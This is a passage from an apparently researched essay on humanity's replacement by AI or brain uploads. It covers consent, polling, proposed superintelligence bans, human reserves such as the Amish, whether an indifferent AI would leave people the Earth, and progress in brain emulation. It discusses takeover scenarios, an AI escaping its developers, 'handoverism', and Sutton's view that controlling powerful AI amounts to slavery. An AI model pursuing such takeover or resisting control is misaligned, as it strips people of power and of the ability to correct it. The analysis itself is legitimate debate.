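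Hanson is right that human values change. Few medieval Europeans would approve of modern Europe. But if human descendants were going to lose everything worth caring about, that would be a second problem, and it would not make replacement by AI acceptable. Future humans would also inherit our basic capacities for pain, affection and boredom, which is some reason to expect their values to stay closer to ours than an AI's would. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen set of values.

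Sutton and Patel disagreed about how much people should try to shape AI's values. Patel said that parents don't plan their children's careers but do teach them to be honest and decent, and that people could do the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values. There may not be, but parents don't wait for everyone to agree before teaching a child not to hit people. Patel also pointed out that the Nazis were human, so seeing AIs as family would not make it safe to hand them power.

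### The claims of people now alive

Even if artificial successors would be happier than humans, that would not justify killing humans to make way for them. A young family may not throw a pensioner out of her house because they would get more happiness out of it, however large the gain. Her claim to her life is stronger than her claim to the house, and killing her painlessly would still take away the years she had left. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) goes further and argues that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. It considers an artificial successor only as a way of passing on that value if something else, such as an incurable virus, is about to cause extinction.

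The claims of living people rule out killing or dispossessing them, but they don't oblige anyone to have children. If the last humans freely chose not to have children and died of old age after good lives, it would be hard to say whom their successors had wronged. Human extinction could still be a great loss, because people care about what continues after them. A composer, for example, may reasonably hope that somebody will still enjoy her music.

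Advocates of succession sometimes call a preference for humans a prejudice. According to Vox, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Vox's reporter answers that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". A racist could give the same answer about his race, so it is not enough by itself to justify preferring humans.

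A better defence of the preference depends on how people act on it. Parents can spend their money on their own children without proving that those children are better than the neighbours' children, but they can't rob the neighbours to do it. Similarly, people need no special justification for declining to create a successor, because a being that never exists has not lost anything. Someone who thinks it is wrong not to create a happy life will disagree, but they would also have to criticise couples who stop at two children.

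People would need a very good reason to mistreat conscious AIs that already existed. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's argument that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. If those systems are conscious, his argument is a serious objection to some plans for controlling AI. But people could free them without handing over the Earth, just as a slave owner can free a slave without dying.

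### Replacement by uploads or by AI

Uploads would begin with the memories and attachments of particular people. Faithful copies are also more likely than other AIs to be conscious, because they reproduce the workings of a conscious brain. And if uploading preserves identity, some of the people replaced would be among their own successors. Torres (2026), who criticizes all such plans, points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people who reject AI successors still want posthumans to take over, provided the posthumans are transformed human beings.

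Still, in Hanson's scenario most uploads are copies of about 1,000 people, or one in eight million of those alive today, so most people would be replaced by copies of strangers. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* also questions whether uploads would look after the world better than humans do. They might solve problems such as global warming faster, but if they all lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson imagines, a few large bombs could kill them all.

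Long selection would wear away the advantage they started with. Suppose each round of copying and editing preserved 99 per cent of what had made the uploads recognisably human. After 500 rounds, less than 1 per cent would be left:

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

If each round preserved 99.9 per cent, about 61 per cent would remain. Human origins therefore matter a lot in the first generations, but later they matter only if something limits selection. If an AI's makers gave it stable, humane values, it might be closer to people after a million years than an upload's descendants would be. Nobody can yet give an AI such values, so uploads seem the safer successors at first, though not necessarily the better ones in the long run.

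### Consent

Replacement would be easiest to defend if people chose it, as they might by having fewer children. A population stays steady when women average about 2.1 children. If they averaged 1.5, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the one before, and a population of 8 billion would fall to a million in about 27 generations, or 800 years.

But low birth rates would probably not continue for that long, because people who want large families leave more descendants. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious group in which the average woman has nine children. If a group of one million doubled every generation, it would reach 8 billion after 13 generations, or about 400 years. Voluntary extinction would therefore require nearly everyone to keep choosing it, including people raised to reject it. Similarly, if 90 per cent of humanity uploaded willingly, 800 million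 people would remain, and the uploaders' consent would not apply to them.

Moravec's scenario involves a still weaker form of choice. He imagined people buying a robot to clean the house, then one that learns, then one that seems conscious and loves them, and then a more intelligent model. The buyers agree to each purchase without ever agreeing to the end of humanity. Moravec told Platt that progress is "inflicted on people", and that those who disliked it would get used to it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* distinguishes between a future in which humanity decides that it is happy to leave the future to worthy descendants and one in which it hands over control unintentionally, in a way that few people would endorse.

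People could also give up control without being replaced. The idea that they should let a benevolent AI govern them is known as "handoverism". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a worker at a large AI company who calls this "not my preferred outcome" but sees no other option once superintelligence exists. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Amodei has rejected the idea, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Everyone could remain alive and comfortable after a handover, but they would have no power to refuse later changes.

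### What the public wants

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports the results of a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies would regard as successes.

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
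| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Other polls had similar results. In an AP-NORC poll covered by Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 8 in 10 respondents wanted AI kept under human control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

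Opinion is less settled on what to do. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls, in which 55 to 77 per cent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending partly on the question. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is hard to reconcile with the 58 per cent who would press the button.

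Anyone who agrees with Sutton that change should be voluntary has to take these answers seriously, because most respondents do not want even the milder step of living under a superintelligent AI. But a majority can be wrong about which future would be best, and people who dislike an idea now may come to accept it. The polls also cover only Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the world's population.

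## Stopping the change, or keeping a place for people who stay as they are

People who want to go on living as they do now could try to stop anyone from building the machines that would replace them, or they could let others build the machines and ask only for a reserve where they can live without them. If a ban held, it would preserve their way of life, including their wages, because employers would still need human workers. A reserve would be safe only as long as those with more power respected its borders.

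### Not building the machines

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that governments close the "gates" to AI that is at once autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than people. He compares this with the limits governments have set on nuclear technology, weapons in space and the genetic engineering of humans. Instead of such AI, he wants powerful tools that stay under human direction. For example, a program can predict the shapes of proteins better than any chemist but be unable to do anything else.

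Governments would enforce the limit partly by capping compute. They would have to keep lowering the cap, because developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. According to *Keep The Future Human*, an industry restricted to tools would still be enormous. But if developers built a separate tool for each kind of job, people could run out of work without anyone breaking the limit, and in Korinek and Suh's simulations wages can collapse before machines are able to do every task.

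The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a shorter and much broader appeal, followed in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the first to sign. In the organisers' own polling, reported in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent preferred the status quo.

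The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, begins its list of dangers with economic displacement and ends with extinction. But the ban would do more to prevent extinction than displacement. It covers only AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, so it would still allow AI that merely equalled humans at a lower price, which would be enough to end most wages.

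In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar ban in a bill. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. An upload of a good lawyer running at a thousand times human speed might be illegal under that definition. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

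The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a milder proposal on 30 November 2026, asking countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
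- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He did not call for a halt. In September more than 70 members of parliament had asked him to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by their colleague Alex Sobel, but his government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

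Taken literally, though, Burnham's principle might require a ban. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The principle implies that a developer shouldn't build its next model unless it can show that people will keep control of it, but none of the four guardrails clearly requires the developer to stop. The principle also doesn't specify which humans keep control, so a few company owners could command every machine while everyone else lost their wages.

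The four biggest AI labs also endorsed a slower pace of development, all within nine hours in September 2026, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Two months earlier, 1,386 AI company employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks these competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. A company that wants everyone to slow down may still speed up if it doubts that the others will slow down.

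### Whether delay would make things worse

A ban on uploading that eventually ended might leave people worse prepared than no ban at all. Hanson argued that delay would make the arrival of uploads more sudden as well as more unequal.

Suppose an upload costs $100,000 a year to run at human speed when uploading first becomes possible, and the cost halves every two years. Without a ban, uploads at first compete only for jobs that pay more than $100,000. They reach jobs paying $50,000 after two years and $12,500 after six, so most workers get some warning. After a 20-year ban, an upload would cost about $100 a year from the start and could undercut almost everyone as soon as investors had made enough copies. Hanson thought such a sudden change would also carry a greater risk of military and social upheaval, and he recommended speeding up research on uploading instead.

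He did not believe this about every technology. In a footnote, he suggested that a delay would probably make the arrival of nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would be less far behind it by then. The effect of a delay therefore depends on whether it mainly improves the new technology's ingredients or its rivals.

Delaying AGI would make its arrival more sudden in some ways and less sudden in others. If chips kept getting cheaper while a ban stopped developers from training new models, developers could train and copy AGI on a huge scale once the ban ended, much as in Hanson's example. But the tools that Aguirre would allow would also improve, so the step from the best legal AI to AGI would be smaller. A strict ban would also slow chip progress, because AI companies now buy so many advanced chips, whereas computers in 1994 were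 improving for other reasons. Hanson's point about suddenness therefore applies only partly to AI, and mostly to bans that don't affect chip production.

The point about inequality applies less well to AI. Hanson worried that copies of the first few dozen people to upload would fill nearly all the jobs. AI doesn't copy any particular person, so inequality would depend on who owned the AI. A delay could reduce inequality if governments used the time to give the public a stake, or increase it if one country kept developing AI in secret and got far ahead.

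Delaying AI also has a benefit that hardly arises with uploads. Researchers might use a ban to find a reliable way of giving an AI the values they choose, whereas an upload starts out with the values of the person it copies. Someone who thinks that 20 years of work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 25 per cent to 15 per cent has a good reason to accept a more abrupt loss of jobs afterwards. Hanson's objection therefore seems strong against delaying uploads but weak against delaying AI, so long as researchers use the time well.

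### Keeping part of the world

If nobody can stop the change, people who decline it might still keep a place to live. A reader commenting on *On Eating the Sun* argues that in any system that respected human rights even a little, probably the vast majority of people would want to live on Earth in their physical bodies, and many would want children.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, imagined several ways of providing for them in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In his "libertarian utopia", property rights divide the Earth into machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones. The human-only zones exclude any machine as intelligent as a person. They resemble Restrepo's no-AGI zone, except that people choose to live in them. In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, a friendly superintelligence runs the world and offers sectors for different ways of life,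 including one for people who want to grow their own food without the danger of famine or disease. A "protector god" helps people so discreetly that many doubt it exists. A "zookeeper" AI keeps humans alive, but they feel like zoo animals and are miserable. People in the benevolent dictator's sectors have as little power to change their situation as people in the zoo, so both groups have to hope that the AI's idea of a good life is close to their own.

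Moravec preferred to give the Earth to humans and space to the machines. Hanson advised against banishing uploads to space or the seas, and wanted them to live, work and borrow money among ordinary humans. He observed that short people don't rise up and kill tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall, while neighbouring nations and separated ethnic groups often fight. The integration Hanson wanted would be hard to combine with a zone whose residents had moved there to get away from uploads, although a community can live apart and still trade with its neighbours.

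### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, already do this. Most of them travel by horse and buggy and do without mains electricity at home. Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimates that there were about 411,000 Amish in 2025, up from 178,000 in 2000. At that rate, their population doubles about every 21 years. So a community can reject much of modern technology and still grow within one of the world's richest economies.

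The Amish can keep their way of life because the surrounding society lets them. They can buy land, and courts and police protect their title to it. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Amish refuse military service, so other people defend the country.

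They also need money. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, land has become so expensive that many Amish have given up farming and make a living from carpentry, building and shops. Many of their customers come from outside the community. Under full automation, those customers could get the same furniture more cheaply from a machine, and might buy from the Amish only if they particularly wanted Amish-made furniture.

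Even a family that grew all its own food could lose its farm to rising property taxes. At a tax rate of 1 per cent, a family with a $1 million farm would owe $10,000 a year. If data-centre companies bid up the price of land twentyfold, the tax would rise to $200,000. The family could sell and be rich, but it would no longer have a farm, and other land nearby would be just as expensive. Barnett's argument that machines would compete with people for land therefore applies to some landowners as well as to tenants. A lasting reserve would need its own tax rules, and probably a ban on selling land to outsiders.

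Such a place would also need to limit its population. If the Amish kept doubling every 21 years, there would be about 13 million of them in 105 years, and they would need 32 times as much land as they have now.

Other reserves have fared worse. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota Sioux by treaty. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. The Amish may be secure partly because they have never owned anything their neighbours wanted so badly.

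### What it would cost to leave people the Earth

Machines that had spread through the solar system might have little use for the Earth. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, so 8 billion people need

8 × 10^9 × 100 watts = 0.8 terawatts

where a terawatt is a trillion watts. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth depends on the Earth's radius (6,370 kilometres) and its distance from the Sun (149.6 million kilometres):

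(6,370 / (2 × 149,600,000))^2 ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

| What people would keep | Power | Fraction of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people | 0.8 terawatts | 2 × 10^−15 |
| All the energy people use today | About 20 terawatts | 5 × 10^−14 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | About 174,000 terawatts | 4.5 × 10^−10 |

In an economy the size of today's world economy, the fraction in the bottom row would come to about $50,000 a year.

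Keeping the Earth for biological humans would mean giving up a far larger share of resources if machines needed matter more than light. The Earth makes up about 0.2 per cent of the mass of all the planets, which is five million times its share of the sunlight. Most of the rest is in the giant planets, where solid material would be hard to reach. The Earth has about half the total mass of the four rocky planets.

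### Whether an indifferent owner would pay

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argued against the expectation that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compared the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 out of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury goods magnate. Yudkowsky argued that Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. He also won't pay a stranger $77 for a biscuit, even if he would enjoy it, because he can buy biscuits elsewhere for much less.

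Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the solar system is irrelevant to whether an AI would leave people enough sunlight to live. An AI that wanted people to live could support them on a small part of the light that already falls on the Earth, but one that didn't care would take all of it, even for a very small gain.

Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that AIs will be satisfied with a little. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Even a lazy AI might create an energetic assistant because that was the easiest way to reach its goal. He favours an international treaty that stops anyone from developing superintelligence, a stricter version of the bans described above.

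His argument is convincing about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. But Arnault is not indifferent to everyone, and readers of the essay pointed out that he has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that superintelligences might care a little about what happens to people. If *s* is the largest fraction of its resources that an AI would give up to let people keep the Earth, and *c* is the fraction it would cost, the AI spares them when

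*s* > *c*

For sunlight alone, *s* could be as low as one part in a billion.

Yudkowsky answers that a donor supports his own causes, and there are countless things an AI could care about slightly. Humanity has an advantage over a random stranger, because it already exists and the AI came from it. But slight goodwill may not be enough if the other machines are taking the planet apart, because the AI would then have to build an artificial habitat for people as well as give up some sunlight for them.

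Agreements might protect people even from AIs that don't care about them. In an objection to Yudkowsky's essay, Barnett argued that an AI considering whether to kill people would have to take into account that they would fight back, and that killing them would violate whatever laws and norms they shared with the machines. An AI might also keep its promises to humans to show other AIs that it can be trusted. That reason is weaker, because an AI could cheat a powerless partner and still deal honestly with its equals. Both reasons would matter much less if one AI became strong enough to ignore everybody else.

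### The dangerous early years

The fractions in the table apply to machines that already collect most of the Sun's energy. The first AGIs and uploads will run on Earth, where they will need land for factories, electricity for computers and a way to get rid of heat. Hanson wrote that billions of his 7-millimetre uploads could live in a single high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. Three billion of them at 16 watts each would use 48 gigawatts, roughly as much as Britain uses on a cold winter evening, and all of it would turn into heat inside the building.

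Fast minds might also delay leaving Earth. Hanson expected space to seem more forbidding to them because every journey and message would seem to take longer. For an upload running at a thousand times human speed, a three-day trip to the Moon would feel like about eight years, and waiting for a radio reply from there would feel like 43 minutes instead of under three seconds.

As long as the machines stayed on Earth, people would occupy land the machines could use. Farming takes up about a tenth of the Earth's surface, so machines confined to the planet would give up about a tenth of the available area by leaving people that land. Machines that had spread through the solar system could leave people the whole Earth and give up only its share of the Sun's light. The first fraction is some 200 million times as large as the second. An AI willing to give up no more than a millionth of its resources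 would therefore spare people once it had spread through the solar system, but not before.

Waste heat could become a problem within a decade or so. If energy use doubled every 18 months, as output does in Hanson's model of an all-machine workforce, it would grow in about ten years from 20 terawatts to 1 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. If that energy came from nuclear reactors, the waste heat would then warm the planet by roughly 1°C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. Five years later the warming would be about 9°C, which would ruin most harvests but still allow computers to run.

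People would also have the most bargaining power in these years, while the machines still needed them to run mines and power stations. An agreement to leave the Earth to people would have to come before full automation, and the machines or their owners would then have to keep it during the period when they gave up the most by doing so.

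## Whether uploads could arrive before AI

Whether people share those early years with uploads or only with AI depends on which comes first. If AGI comes first, there may never be an upload economy like the one Hanson describes, since it could last only until AI did the same jobs for less. The order also matters to anyone who wants to go on living as an upload, because they need the technology before they die.

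Some researchers also hope that uploads could help make AI safe, since uploads would start out with human values. But they would have to exist while people were still working out how to build AI. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that he took up brain emulation mainly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, but has become less sure that it would help because AI is developing so quickly.

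### What it takes to emulate a brain

Schons, a doctor who led a large survey of the field, divides the project into three tasks: mapping the brain's wiring, recording its activity and building a computer model that fits both.

To map the wiring, researchers cut a dead brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes and use software to follow each neuron from slice to slice. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or runs two together, so people have to check the results. Checking takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly's neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse's, which has many more branches. At 40 hours per neuron, checking a whole mouse brain would keep about 1.4 million people busy for a year.

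Recording neural activity requires a living brain. Implanted electrodes usually record no more than 1,000 neurons at a time, and they damage the tissue. Researchers can also engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This method can record up to a million neurons about 20 times a second, but only in an area a few millimetres wide. Schons estimates that recording every neuron often enough would take 14 billion measurements a second in a mouse and 17 trillion in a human. The best recordings today make about 20 million.

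The recordings matter because a wiring map, or connectome, doesn't show how each cell behaves. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the synapses' exact strength, how long signals take to cross them or the electrical properties of the cells. Suppose neuron A has ten synapses onto neuron B, and B fires when it receives ten units of current. If each synapse passes one unit, a signal from A makes B fire. If each passes half a unit, B doesn't fire, even though the map is the same.

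An upload would also have to learn, and learning changes the strength of synapses. A model that kept every synapse fixed might respond as the person would for a minute or so, but it could never remember a conversation. To discover the rules of learning, researchers would like to watch the same synapses change over hours and days, but the methods that show every synapse in a piece of brain work only on dead tissue.

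### How far researchers have got

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of this work. It distinguishes a simulation, which may produce a brain's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal process. It counts a recording as covering the whole brain only if it captures at least 95 per cent of the neurons individually. Nobody has achieved this in any animal.

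The table combines their figures with those in Schons's essay.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten worms | About half the neurons | Basic movement in a virtual body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | One brain scanned, with a full map expected in 2026 | About 80% of the brain | Basic models of the whole brain |
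| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | A female brain, and a male brain and nerve cord | Part of the brain | Whole brain, for a few behaviours |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons | Up to a million neurons | Pieces, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Small samples | Right number of neurons, but guessed wiring |

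The human model ran at Fudan University in China in 2024, on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI. Each second of brain activity took two minutes to compute. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real neuron has. They showed that a supercomputer can simulate 86 billion simple neurons, but the result was not a copy of that person.

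A three-page summary of the survey, also called *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), traces the cost of mapping a neuron from about $16,000 in 1986, the year of the first worm connectome, towards about $1 by 2030. It gives budget thresholds of $1 billion for mapping a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one. Because the total cost is the number of neurons times the cost of each, staying within these budgets depends heavily on the price per neuron continuing to fall.

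| Cost per neuron | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

Schons puts recent costs at about $100 per neuron for small animals such as flies, and says that checking alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Reaching $1 per neuron therefore depends largely on software doing the checking. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. Other groups label each neuron with its own colour, or swell brain tissue to many times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. Schons expects a first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars if checking becomes almost automatic. Scaling up from the mouse, he estimates about $100 billion for the first human map and tens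 of billions for each one after that.

Each person uploaded would need a separate brain map. Investors would pay for a map only if that person's copies could earn back the cost, and once AGI exists, there might be no one whose copies could.

According to the summary, the main barrier is a lack of experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Researchers have had the wiring of the worm C. elegans since 1986, and a single chip from that decade could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has. They still can't emulate it faithfully, partly because it coils and swings its head so much that they can record less than a third of its neurons when it moves freely.

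According to the summary, the capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, getting from today's 20 million measurements a second to the 17 trillion needed for a human brain would take about 85 years. Even at tenfold per decade, it would take about 60. Schons hopes researchers can avoid recording every neuron by studying small animals to learn how to infer a cell's behavior from its structure and chemistry. He calls this approach speculative but surprisingly neglected.

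### The "uploaded" fly

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of a whole fly brain. According to Mineault, they gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection with a very simple rule:

strength = *w* × *n*

where *n* is the number of synapses, counted as negative if they inhibit the receiving cell, and *w* is a single constant for the whole brain, which they found by trial and error. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it produced activity like that of a real fly feeding. It also reproduced a grooming response.

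That result is impressive given such crude assumptions, and it is good evidence that wiring explains part of a fly's behaviour. But Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was kept silent so that it wouldn't interfere, and that the model did not fly, learn or sing. Success with flies may also not carry over to larger animals. Mineault explains that brains are similar from one fly to another and that their wiring drives their behaviour, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex.

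In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company in which Shiu holds equity, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. Futurism quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as saying that the behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The chief executive then seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly.

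Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes a program that passes taste and touch signals to Shiu's brain model every 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, of which a real fly has more than 1,000, and converts their activity into instructions such as turning or walking forward. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon's researchers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing, and what the fly sees has little effect on what it does.

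The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, objects in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a virtual body that can already walk will make almost any signal look like behaviour. It would instead test whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted Hayworth's comment.

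The paper *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, August 2026) supports the foundation's objection. The researchers connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to the body of a virtual fly. They fed signals from the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the separate network, and the researchers argue that randomly connected neurons would have done as well as the worm's.

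This means that lifelike walking provides almost no evidence that a brain model is right. But this doesn't show that Eon's brain model is wrong, since that model uses a fly's wiring and neurons whose roles biologists have studied.

Better wiring data arrived the following month, when Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. Tom's Hardware puts the number of neurons at more than 166,000 in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The map includes the nerve cord, which carries commands to the body, so researchers may be able to use it to replace some of the links that Eon set by hand. Programmers soon had the virtual brain playing video games, but Mineault found that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly in a music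 game, for instance, had trained on one song and couldn't play others.

### Which is ahead

Schons thinks researchers could produce an accurate, well-tested emulation of a fly or a fish larva within three to eight years. If they succeed, his optimistic guess is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He would not be surprised if the mouse took ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The first human emulation would combine data from many brains, so it would not be a copy of any particular person. Schons gives no date for uploading an individual with their memories and personality, which he considers even more speculative.

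Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, gives 2064 as his median date for the technology, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that the company Eon wants to emulate a complete mouse brain within two years, but nothing Eon has released so far makes that likely.

AI is far ahead of uploading. In their November 2026 report for METR, Kinniment and colleagues measured progress by the length of task, mostly in software, that a model can complete in half of its attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled person would take. That length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now manage up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, before the end of 2028 models would be completing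 tasks that take a person a full working year.

The trend could slow, and a model that succeeds at software tasks isn't necessarily an AGI. Hong found that leading models still fall short of a good employee at everyday office work. But for uploads to come first, AGI would have to be more than 20 years away if Schons's optimistic date for uploads is right, and about 38 years away if Sandberg's is.

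More money could narrow the gap. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, while AI attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year. However, researchers need years to learn how to handle brain tissue, so a sudden increase in funding would take time to have much effect. A long and effective ban on AGI seems the most plausible way for uploads to come first, provided the ban didn't also cover uploads. Senator Sanders's bill might cover them.

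### Whether uploads would soon follow AGI

AGI could help emulation in many ways, such as checking maps and designing experiments. Schons doubts that this would speed up the whole project much, because dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as chemistry and physics allow.

Even a superintelligence would have to wait for cells to grow. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and a scan destroys the brain, so nobody should scan a person before finding out on mice whether the scan captures everything that matters. With almost unlimited money, thousands of microscopes and few mistakes, the work might go roughly like this:

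| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Grow neurons, work out how they learn and test the rules | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan and emulate mice, and compare them with living ones | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain and build the model | 2 to 4 months |

That comes to between 7 and 20 months. These are guesses, and testing whether an upload stays true to the person over several years could take much longer. But they suggest that someone who wants to become an upload has a better chance with AI than with unaided neuroscience. A person aged 60 in 2026 would be 98 in 2064. She would also need the AI, or whoever controlled it, to spend billions of dollars on uploading people.

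The first uploads would be too expensive to work for a living. Schons estimates that a human brain model made of the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs. At a rent of $2 an hour each, that is

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

A human lawyer who earns $100,000 for 2,000 hours of work costs $50 an hour. The upload would have to become 800 times cheaper to match that, which would take about 19 years if computing costs halved every two years. Better programs could shorten this, since most neurons are silent at any moment and a program doesn't have to keep recalculating them. But the same chips could run many AI lawyers in the meantime.

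Early uploads would probably not think very fast either. If the model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, running it at 1,000 times human speed would leave the chips 0.1 microseconds for each step, but a message takes about a microsecond to cross a large data centre. Waiting for messages was also the main reason the Fudan model ran so slowly. Current hardware may limit uploads to a few times human speed. The tiny mechanical computers in Hanson's 1994 essay would remove this limit, but AI could use them too.

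### Uploads as a route to safer AI

People who hope uploads could make AI safer have several plans for them. Trusted people could make copies of themselves to supervise AI or do years of safety research in a few months. Researchers could gradually make an upload more intelligent, hoping to create a superintelligence that still cares about people. Or they could study an upload to learn how human values work. The organiser of the debate *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* called the proposal it discussed, for a major uploading effort, "huge if true".

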